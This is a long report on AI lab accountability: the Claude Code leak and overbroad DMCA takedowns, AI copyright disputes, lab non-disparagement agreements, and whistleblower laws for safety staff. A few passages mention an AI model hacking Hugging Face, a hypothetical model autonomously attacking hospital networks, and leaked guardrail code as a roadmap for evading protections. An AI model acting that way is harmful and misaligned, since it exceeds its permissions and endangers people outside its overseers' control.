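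Many of the disabled repositories were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes several affected developers, including Daniel San, whose fork contained only skills, examples and documentation, and a developer known as Theo, who had edited one skill. Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the takedown abuse and said it was "neither OK, nor legal" to file a notice against something that broke no copyright. Orosz fairly describes how the system should work, but a court would probably ask whether Anthropic knew its claim was false.

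Within hours, Anthropic narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of those disabled, and asked GitHub to restore the rest. Cherny said the wider takedown was "not intentional". His colleague Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake", according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, a digest of an Ars Technica report.

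Neither explanation makes clear who misunderstood whom. Anthropic may have expected GitHub to act only on the addresses it listed, but it had reason to expect broader action. After the earlier exposure, Anthropic sent a notice in March 2025 that listed fewer than 200 forks and said "all or most" of them infringed. GitHub (2025) disabled all 438 repositories in the network and published a note explaining why. A separate notice that month targeted a coding assistant someone had built from the extracted code. This network was much smaller, and GitHub (2025) treated all of it as infringing because Anthropic had identified every fork known at the time.

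| Notice | What the sender listed | Repositories affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, March 2025, copies of Claude Code | One repository and fewer than 200 forks | 438 |
| Anthropic, March 2025, assistant built from its code | One repository and 11 forks | 15 |
| Anthropic, March 2026, copies of Claude Code | One repository and 96 forks | About 8,100, later cut to 97 |
| WeMod (a games software company), November 2026 | Four files in one repository | About 102,000 |

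The WeMod case shows that the problem is wider than Anthropic. An unrelated notice in August 2025 had already covered 9,225 repositories, and GitHub's takedowns that year affected about 47,000, from only 2,661 notices. GitHub's rule makes overreach easy, but the rule depends on what the sender says about the forks, and what Anthropic said was wrong for many of them. In the 2025 notices, Anthropic's representative claimed to have reviewed a "representative number" of forks. Anyone who did the same in 2026 should have come across some of the harmless ones, unless they looked only at forks they already suspected.

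### Why the code stayed available

Even an accurately targeted notice would have had limited effect. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, by the developer wshoffner, reports that by the time Anthropic withdrew the update, people had also stored the code on decentralised services that do not respond to takedown notices. US copyright law gives Anthropic no practical way to remove a file from a service that has no operator willing to respond.

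Other people rewrote the code instead of copying it. Within a day, Korean developer Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rebuild the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. Jin published it on GitHub as "Claw-Code", and about 100,000 users bookmarked it. Jin also said that free credit from xAI for its Grok model had "greatly helped" with the rewrite. At the time, xAI was fighting California in court to protect its own trade secrets.

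It is hard to say whether a rewrite like this infringes copyright. Copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does, so a rival may generally study how software works and write something similar. Ball (2026) points out in *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* that a company would need a patent to protect the function itself. A close translation is riskier because the law can treat it as an adaptation of the original, like a French translation of a novel.

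Software companies have traditionally reduced this risk by having one team describe what the original program does and a second team, which never sees the original, write new code from that description. Jenkins doubts that an AI rewrite achieves the same separation, and thinks Claw-Code may well count as an adaptation. Its developers say that independent audits found none of Anthropic's proprietary code in it. When Jenkins wrote at the end of April, no court had compared the two programs, and Claw-Code was still online.

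Anthropic's ownership of the original is also uncertain, because American copyright requires a human author and Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, could not register copyright in a picture whose only listed author was an AI system. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026.

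*Thaler* does not settle who owns Claude Code, since Anthropic's engineers presumably chose what to build, gave the instructions and edited some of the results. The question is how much of this a person must do to count as the author. The US Copyright Office refuses protection when the AI system, not the person, determines the traditional elements of authorship. The applicant in *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a pending case, is challenging such a refusal for an image he made using hundreds of prompts. If he loses, giving instructions may not be enough to make someone an author, and Anthropic might own only the parts that people wrote, edited or arranged.

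heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes Anthropic as "treading on thin ice" for this reason. That may be too strong for a takedown notice, because some human contribution to a program of this size is very likely, and copying the whole program would copy that contribution too. The problem would be more serious in a lawsuit over a rewrite, where Anthropic would have to show that the parts the rewrite took were ones it owned. Ball suggests that the company may prefer not to bring such a case. A defeat could also weaken its customers' rights in code they had written with Claude.

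Anthropic could also bring a trade-secret claim, but only if it took reasonable steps to keep the code secret. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, from the legal newsletter theinnovationattorney, argues that publishing the code severely compromised any such claim. An earlier exposure of the same product in 2025 would make it even harder for Anthropic to argue that its precautions were reasonable.

### The charge of hypocrisy

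Critics were quick to compare the takedowns with Anthropic's own use of other people's work. Landymore, in *Anthropic Suddenly Cares Intensely About Intellectual Property*, makes the accusation most fully, and Ball adds the legal detail. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. Anthropic downloaded millions of pirated books to help develop its models, without paying the authors.
2. When authors sued, it argued that the piracy should not matter if it eventually put the books to a sufficiently new use.
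3. When its own code got out, it used copyright to stop other people from having copies, whatever they meant to do with them.
4. A company that demands protection it would deny to others is applying a double standard.
5. A company with a double standard on copyright deserves less trust when it says it acts on principle.

The first premise is well supported. Anthropic downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror, and did not dispute in court that it had downloaded pirated books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI models on books was fair use, which copyright law allows without permission. He refused to extend this ruling to the pirated library and left that question for a jury. Landymore writes that the judge had deemed the use of the pirated books illegal, but the case never reached a verdict. Anthropic settled in August 2025 without admitting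 wrongdoing.

The settlement was worth $1.5 billion, the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). It covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each before costs and fees, four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), issued on July 20, records that authors and publishers had claimed 91% of the works by mid-April. They gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying but kept any claims about what its models produce and about anything the company did on or after August 25, 2025. Several people have since appealed the approval.

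The second premise is also accurate. Alsup said Anthropic's argument would let AI companies pirate whatever they liked without ever having to show that they used it only for a lawful purpose.

The third premise is weaker. Anthropic's notice targeted repositories that republished its code for anyone to download. Anthropic had copied books for its own use, and the claims it settled did not involve putting them online for the public. Someone could consistently believe that an AI company may learn from a book but that nobody may republish the whole of it. Anthropic also left Claw-Code, a rewrite that a more aggressive company might have challenged, alone for at least the first month.

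But the two positions do conflict over downloading. If a programmer downloads the exposed code, studies it and writes a quite different tool, Anthropic's argument in the books case implies that the new use should excuse the unauthorised copy. Anthropic's 2025 notice against the assistant built from its code is hard to reconcile with that argument, although the assistant reused much of the original code, so its maker could not have claimed only to have learned from it. Anthropic would clearly contradict itself if it sued a rival merely for studying the exposed code.

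Anthropic's defenders have several replies. Even Landymore accepts that the company was within its rights to send the notice. Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year in February 2026, and almost any software company would try to protect a product like that. Ball notes that musicians and record labels often defend one copyright claim while pursuing another without anyone thinking them hypocrites. Anthropic also corrected the overreach within hours, which answers the complaint about innocent developers but doesn't reconcile its views on copyright. Defenders also point out that no weights or customer data got out, but that addresses a separate worry about how much harm the exposure did.

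Anthropic's copyright response should be treated with caution as evidence of whether the company can be trusted in general. People reasonably judge a company's integrity partly by whether it follows the rules it wants others to follow, but a company can take every legal advantage over books and still run its safety tests honestly. To the extent that there is a double standard, it is a reason to expect Anthropic to argue for its own interests in court. A broken promise about copyright would be stronger evidence about safety.

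### Competence and integrity

Competent companies make mistakes like these fairly often. In late 2025, for example, Apple released a redesigned App Store website with debugging files that let anyone read its code. A single packaging error is therefore weak evidence of poor security. Anthropic's repeated mistakes are more worrying. It exposed the same product's code twice in about 13 months, and its main remedy in 2026, more automation, was available after the first exposure. Files on Anthropic's website were public unless someone remembered to restrict them, so a single lapse was again enough to expose them. Anthropic also repeated in its sworn notice a claim about forks that had already caused a whole network to be taken down.

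Critics sometimes claim more than the evidence supports. In *Anthropic's Spectacular Hypocrisy on Code, Copyright, and the Public Domain*, galratner quotes a developer who complained that Claude Code had "zero tests". Companies commonly leave tests out of the software they ship, so the absence of tests from the exposed files would not prove that Anthropic never wrote any.

It is also unclear how much a packaging error reveals about the security of model weights. A company can let one engineer publish a routine update while requiring several people to approve access to its weights. The leak doesn't show that Anthropic's controls on its weights failed, but it does show that the company can know about a weakness in a procedure and not fix it well enough. An auditor of its weight security would want to check whether that happens there too.

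Anthropic did fairly well on integrity. It confirmed both exposures as soon as reporters asked, explained roughly how they had happened and reversed the mistaken takedowns. It deserves only partial credit for the confirmations, because outsiders had found the files and denial would have been pointless. Its statement that the code exposure was "not a security breach" was true in the sense that nobody had broken in, but it made the event sound smaller than it was. Carelessness is a better explanation than intent for the takedowns of harmless forks of its own public repository, since they angered customers and gained the company nothing.

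Anthropic's takedown notices asserted copyright, a commercial right, and the company did not claim that it was protecting a business secret for the public's safety.

A document from the books lawsuit is less flattering. Anthropic had run a project to buy millions of used books, cut off their bindings, scan the pages and throw the paper away. The judge did not find this illegal, but an internal plan from 2024, which Landymore quotes from the *Washington Post*, included the line "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this." Disclosing the project would have embarrassed the company without endangering anyone, so the secrecy was self-serving. This document matters more than anything in the takedown notice for judging the reasons Anthropic gives for keeping things secret.

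### Did the exposed material bear on a safety commitment?

The exposed code included some of the instructions and guardrails that govern how Claude behaves as a coding agent. Melissa Bischoping of the cybersecurity firm Tanium said it gave adversaries a "roadmap" that might help them get around protections, though she said they could have learned the same things more slowly by studying the finished program. Outsiders had already reverse-engineered parts of Claude Code, so any protection that depended on keeping its code secret was already fragile before March 2026.

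This made Anthropic's safeguards somewhat easier to study, but it is not the same as breaking a promise. The most important security commitment in Anthropic's safety framework concerns model weights, which stayed secret. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, did not clearly distinguish the leaked code from the model in a letter to the company on April 2. Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) quotes him warning that the United States would lose its advantage if somebody replicated Claude. A rival with the harness could build a better coding tool but would still need its own model to run it.

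People who went through the code also reported unreleased features, including Kairos, an agent that would stay on and start tasks without being asked, and a system that recorded when users swore or seemed frustrated. Cherny described the recording system as one way to tell whether people were having a good experience. These features may matter to customers, and a permanently active agent would raise its own safety questions if Anthropic released it. But neither Nolan nor Axios reported anything in the code that contradicted a published safety commitment. This is mildly reassuring because outsiders had half a million lines of Anthropic's private work to search, although a coding tool is an unlikely place to find a hidden test result.

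The draft about Mythos had more to do with safety. Twelve days before Anthropic's own announcement, it revealed that the company believed the model had unprecedented hacking ability and that some customers were already using it. The draft described a plan to help defenders first, and Anthropic's actions in April matched it. This is modest evidence that the plan was sincere, though it would be stronger if the draft had been a private memo instead of a text written for publication. Anthropic had not promised to announce a model at this stage, so the delay broke no commitment. But without the badly configured website, the public could not have known that testing had begun.

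## Can lab employees speak publicly about safety concerns?

Employees who tell the public about unannounced models or failed tests risk losing their jobs or shares, or being sued. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped the contract terms that most directly stopped former employees from criticising them. But confidentiality agreements remain, and American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report concerns to a manager or an official, not to the press. As a result, the public hears what insiders believe more often than it sees their evidence.

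### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release giving up legal claims against the company. The release included a non-disparagement agreement with no end date, and signers could not reveal that the agreement existed. Much of their pay was equity in the company, which "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over several years. According to the exit papers, people who did not sign within 60 days would lose even the equity that had already vested.

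Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The news site Vox published the terms on May 17, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligent AI resigned.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not take it from people who refused to sign. He said he had not known about the threat and should have. Vox then published company documents from 2023, with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel vested equity or bar its holders from the sales where they could cash it in. It also reported that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign their exit papers.

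Altman's signature does not prove that he read every clause. Either he failed to notice that managers were threatening people's pay, which is a failure of competence, or he had read the clauses and his denial was dishonest. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told colleagues that his team had noticed the wording about a month earlier, and he took the blame for how long it had lasted. At least some executives therefore knew before the public did, but OpenAI changed course only after the story came out.

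Within a week of the first report, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the terms bound both sides, and removed those terms from its standard exit papers.

The secrecy clause also stopped some former OpenAI staff from disclosing that they had signed away the right to criticise the company. Before May 2024, an outsider might therefore have taken the scarcity of criticism from former staff as a sign that they had little to criticise.

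In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI insiders had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up SEC whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. SEC rules forbid companies, including private ones, from impeding reports of possible securities violations. The insiders asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports, and that it had already removed its non-disparagement terms.

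If the allegation was accurate, these terms were harder to defend than the ban on public criticism. A lab can't plausibly claim that a confidential report to a regulator would expose its secrets to rivals the way a newspaper article might.

### Agreements at other labs

Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to a public accusation on the internet forum LessWrong, acknowledging that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied the terms to vested equity and had begun removing them that June. He added that anyone who had agreed to such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns.

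*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the clauses were concealed and that Anthropic backed off only after the criticism of OpenAI. The timing fits, since Anthropic began its changes about two weeks after the Vox report. McCandlish also conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether signers could mention them. But severance is extra money that departing employees can turn down, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away pay that people had already earned.

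Meta has publicly enforced a non-disparagement agreement. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, because she had signed such an agreement when she left in 2017. Meta called the book false and defamatory, but the arbitrator ruled on the contract, not the book's truth. Although the memoir was mostly about Facebook's politics and management rather than AI safety, a Meta researcher offered similar terms today would have reason to expect Meta to enforce them.

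In the best-known dispute at xAI, engineer Benjamin De Kraker resigned in February 2025 after posting a personal ranking of AI models that put xAI's unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's. De Kraker said that xAI had called the post confidential and told him to delete it or lose his job. The post had nothing to do with safety, but the dispute shows that a lab may treat even an employee's opinion of an unreleased model as confidential.

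### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

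1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
2. to provide an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. to support open criticism, letting staff raise risks with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets;
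4. not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly met the request about non-disparagement agreements. Meta's pursuit of Wynn-Williams suggests that it has not. Google DeepMind and xAI have made no comparable public promise.

Labs have only partly met the request for an anonymous channel. OpenAI has a hotline that accepts anonymous reports, and California's SB 53 now requires every large developer it covers to provide an anonymous internal process. But the signers asked for a channel that reaches regulators and an outside body with relevant expertise, not only the company's own directors.

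Open criticism is harder to measure, though the signatures give some indication. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. But more than 1,300 employees of leading labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). That letter was safer to sign because it asked the government to act and accused no employer of wrongdoing.

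None of the five labs appears to have accepted the request about confidential information. It would be the hardest request for them to accept, because the employee would decide when the other processes had failed. The signers limited it by accepting that staff should first use an adequate internal process if one existed. A lab could reasonably reply that "adequate" is a matter of opinion, and that a mistaken employee could publish something useful to a weapons maker. But without any exception to confidentiality, a lab can ignore a warning indefinitely and still punish the person who makes it public.

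### What the law protects

Three existing laws and one bill matter most to AI lab employees.

| | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual, including contractors | Trade secrets, to report a suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Immunity from trade-secret claims |
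| California SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Dangers from catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues able to investigate | Court orders, legal fees and other labour-law remedies |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who learn of a breach through work | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The company or an authority; the public in limited cases | Ban on retaliation; compensation under national law |
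| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | AI company employees; contractors too in a 2026 version | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security | Managers and federal authorities | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a company cannot win a trade-secret case against an employee for confidentially giving an official a document containing a trade secret, if the employee did so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The act does not stop the company from firing the employee. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and an employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

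California already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 makes large developers' published safety frameworks binding and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the same protection now covers any employee who reports a suspected breach of either duty.

"Covered employees" may also report a danger when nobody has broken the law. The enacted text of California's SB 53 defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the AI law think tank LawAI, notes that this could mean most people whose work touches on safety or only a small team. For whistleblowing, the law counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property, so information security staff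 may qualify too.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law do not cover contractors, although labs often hire them to test models. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill's protections, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments also narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

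SB 53's protections are stronger once a case reaches court. An employee must show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. The lab must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also order the lab to stop retaliating while the case continues, and when deciding whether to do so must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees into silence.

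This shift in the burden of proof matters because employers rarely admit to retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's special protection for reports of danger would probably not have helped her, because it covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

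California's maximum fine for retaliation is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI doubts that the smaller fine would deter a large developer, though a successful lawsuit could cost the developer much more. LawAI also notes that employees may use the anonymous internal channel if they believe their report in good faith, but they need "reasonable cause" for that belief to win a retaliation claim. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the developer retaliated.

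In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025. A whistleblower can go straight to an authority without telling the company first. They can also go public if the authority fails to act in time, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Someone who meets these conditions is not liable for revealing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to think it necessary. The directive also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not, which could deter people in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

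No American law in the table offers a comparable route to public disclosure. But most staff of the five labs work outside the EU, and it is unclear how much the directive would help someone fired by an American company in California.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far. Its main advantage is that an employee could report a "substantial and specific" danger even if it fell below California's threshold of 50 victims. It would also stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration, where the public might never hear of them.

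### When a model seems dangerous but no law has been broken

Suppose an engineer at a large lab in San Francisco believes that if the lab gives a new model internet access, the model could shut down hospital networks without anyone telling it to, and hundreds of patients could die. Managers have read the same test results and consider the risk acceptable. The lab has followed its safety framework and said nothing false, so nobody has broken the law.

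| What the engineer does | If the job includes handling such risks | If it does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns a manager | SB 53 protects the warning | No clear protection |
| Warns the attorney general | SB 53 protects the warning | No clear protection |
| Gives the attorney general confidential test results | SB 53 bars retaliation; the federal trade-secret immunity probably does not apply | No clear protection |
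| Gives a journalist the same results | None | None |

The federal immunity probably does not apply because the engineer is not reporting a suspected violation of law. A covered employee can still rely on SB 53, which prohibits a lab from enforcing a contract that would prevent the report.

Small changes to the facts would change the answer. If the engineer expected 40 people to die or be seriously injured, with less than $1 billion in damage, SB 53 would not protect even a covered employee who reported the danger. It also would not protect the report if the engineer feared that a criminal might direct the model to attack the hospitals, because the law covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. But if the lab had publicly claimed that its tests showed no such ability, any employee could report the claim as a suspected violation.

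The engineer would be better off in New York, where state law protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. British law, which covers staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, also protects workers who reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law. In the EU, the lab in the example might have broken the law, since the AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An engineer who thought the lab had failed to do so could report a suspected breach.

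The proposed federal act would protect the engineer's report to the government anywhere in the United States, but it would not require the government to act on it. California has the same weakness. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when a lab has broken no law, and that no federal agency has established authority over these risks. The engineer could make a fully protected report and see nothing change. Going to the press might then be the only way to put pressure on the lab, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill is written to protect that.

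Public listings may give staff another way to report safety concerns. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to list. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose their main risks, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. An engineer who thought a prospectus hid a serious test result could report that as a securities matter, but could not do the same for a danger the company had honestly disclosed.

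### The labs' own policies

A lab can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Under the policy, employees can raise concerns with a manager, the legal or personnel departments, or an anonymous hotline. The policy also confirms that they may go to government agencies, and it bars retaliation for reports made in good faith. In mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only leading lab to have published its whistleblowing policy in full.

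Anthropic's March 2026 policy is narrower, since it concerns breaches of the company's safety framework. It allows informal questions, which is useful because a researcher who sees only part of a test may not know whether the lab has broken a promise.

Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that ban retaliation. As listed companies, they must also have procedures for accounting complaints. These documents cover all kinds of misconduct, so they give an AI researcher less guidance about a risk that breaks no rule. xAI's 2025 risk framework says employees can tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, but that statement does not explain who would receive a complaint or what would happen next.

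The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice offers a common standard. Its signs of a healthy attitude to risk include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Of the five labs, only Meta has not signed the chapter.

None of this shows whether staff know about the policies or trust them. A lab could find out by having an outside organisation survey employees anonymously and publish the answers, including how many had raised a concern and what happened afterwards. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, since a lab with no complaints might have no problems or might have employees who are afraid to speak up. SB 53 will provide a little evidence from 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing anonymised yearly information about reports from covered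 employees, but this information will not identify the labs concerned.

A ban on retaliation also leaves room for dispute, because a lab can say it punished an employee for how they handled confidential information, not for raising a concern. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI gave this reason when it fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and that the researchers dispute it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

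On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but raced anyway because they believed nobody else would act as responsibly.

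He also accused executives of speaking more calmly in public than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that many of them choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", while he hears them express fear privately. This part of his account bore most directly on honesty, but he did not name anyone or describe a particular conversation.

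In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) criticised the posts for offering no documents, no examples of leaders ignoring a warning and no project that someone could stop. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told readers that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, because he had revealed nothing new about their practices. Gizmodo reported that Coxon acknowledged he was not revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

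In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in future. His resignation is therefore evidence of his concerns about what Anthropic would do, not evidence that it had broken a safety commitment. He had worked there for only four months, and his job may not have shown him how the company handled its safety tests.

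Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving two months before any of it vested. That makes it easier to believe he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong. He kept equity in OpenAI, which could have given him a motive to criticise a rival, but he had criticised OpenAI just as publicly.

Anthropic responded without attacking Coxon. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a spokesperson said that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. They pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its policy on when to slow development, and said Anthropic supported a lawful, verifiable way for the industry to pace its releases. This was a better answer to a charge of carelessness than to Coxon's charge that a careful company was still building something it could not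 control.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on September 12 for the industry to slow down. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that he told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but argues that they agreed only about the danger. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

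Some of Coxon's former colleagues went further than the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about what AI developers believe. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

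Hubinger's and Marks's posts are better evidence of freedom to speak at Anthropic than Coxon's, because both still worked there and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. In 2024, the OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter all did so anonymously. But Anthropic also says that AI could be catastrophic, so Hubinger and Marks were stating a stronger version of their employer's position. Stronger evidence would be a current employee publicly accusing the company of breaking a specific promise.

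Coxon's case also partly tests OpenAI's reversal. Under the company's old exit terms, a former employee who had signed could not have written those posts without breaking the agreement, and one who had refused to sign would have risked losing vested equity. Coxon criticised OpenAI by name while he still held his vested equity. But he was difficult to punish because his first post had 169 million views within five days, by paddo's count. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares reach on this scale with the 6.1 million views of a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. A company might show less restraint towards a former employee with a few hundred followers.

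Lichtenberg also warns against treating the size of the audience as evidence. People may find a claim more plausible just because they keep seeing it, and anger about data centres had already made the public more receptive than it was in 2024.

Forlini thought a more specific warning might already have brought about change, but the vague one had some effect. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Semafor report that three senators were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill, and that the resignation was a large part of their motivation. Lawmakers can act on a general warning from someone they find credible, but judging whether Anthropic had kept its promises would have required the documents, and Coxon would have had far less legal protection if he had published them.

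## What happens when a lab dismisses safety staff over confidential information?

OpenAI has at least twice fired safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling confidential information, in April 2024 and October 2026. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic by choice and revealed no secrets. Outsiders can seldom tell who is right in disputes over such firings, because the company won't describe the information and a former employee who did might break another rule. The firings still matter to the public because the remaining staff must decide whether they can safely keep talking to outside experts.

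### The Aschenbrenner dismissal

In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking confidential information: Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling superintelligent AI, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the firings came after an internal power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had allegedly leaked.

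That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document about safety and security with three outside researchers, after removing anything sensitive. He said OpenAI staff did this routinely. He had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and he said OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason it fired him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8* that the details are Aschenbrenner's own version.

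A reader of the document could judge whether it was confidential, but it is harder to establish whether OpenAI would have been more lenient without the memo, because that depends on what its managers were thinking.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI. Before joining, they helped start a joint paper on "chain of thought", the intermediate reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The July 2025 paper argued that people can detect some risks by reading this reasoning, but that the method is imperfect and may not last. Researchers call a model "monitorable" if its reasoning can be used this way.

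Korbak was the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and Balesni also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and had co-written *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report that proposed letting outside auditors check labs' private evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had fought to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders look at them.

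OpenAI fired three safety researchers on October 1. A spokesperson said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company also alleged a pattern of misconduct involving several violations, Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

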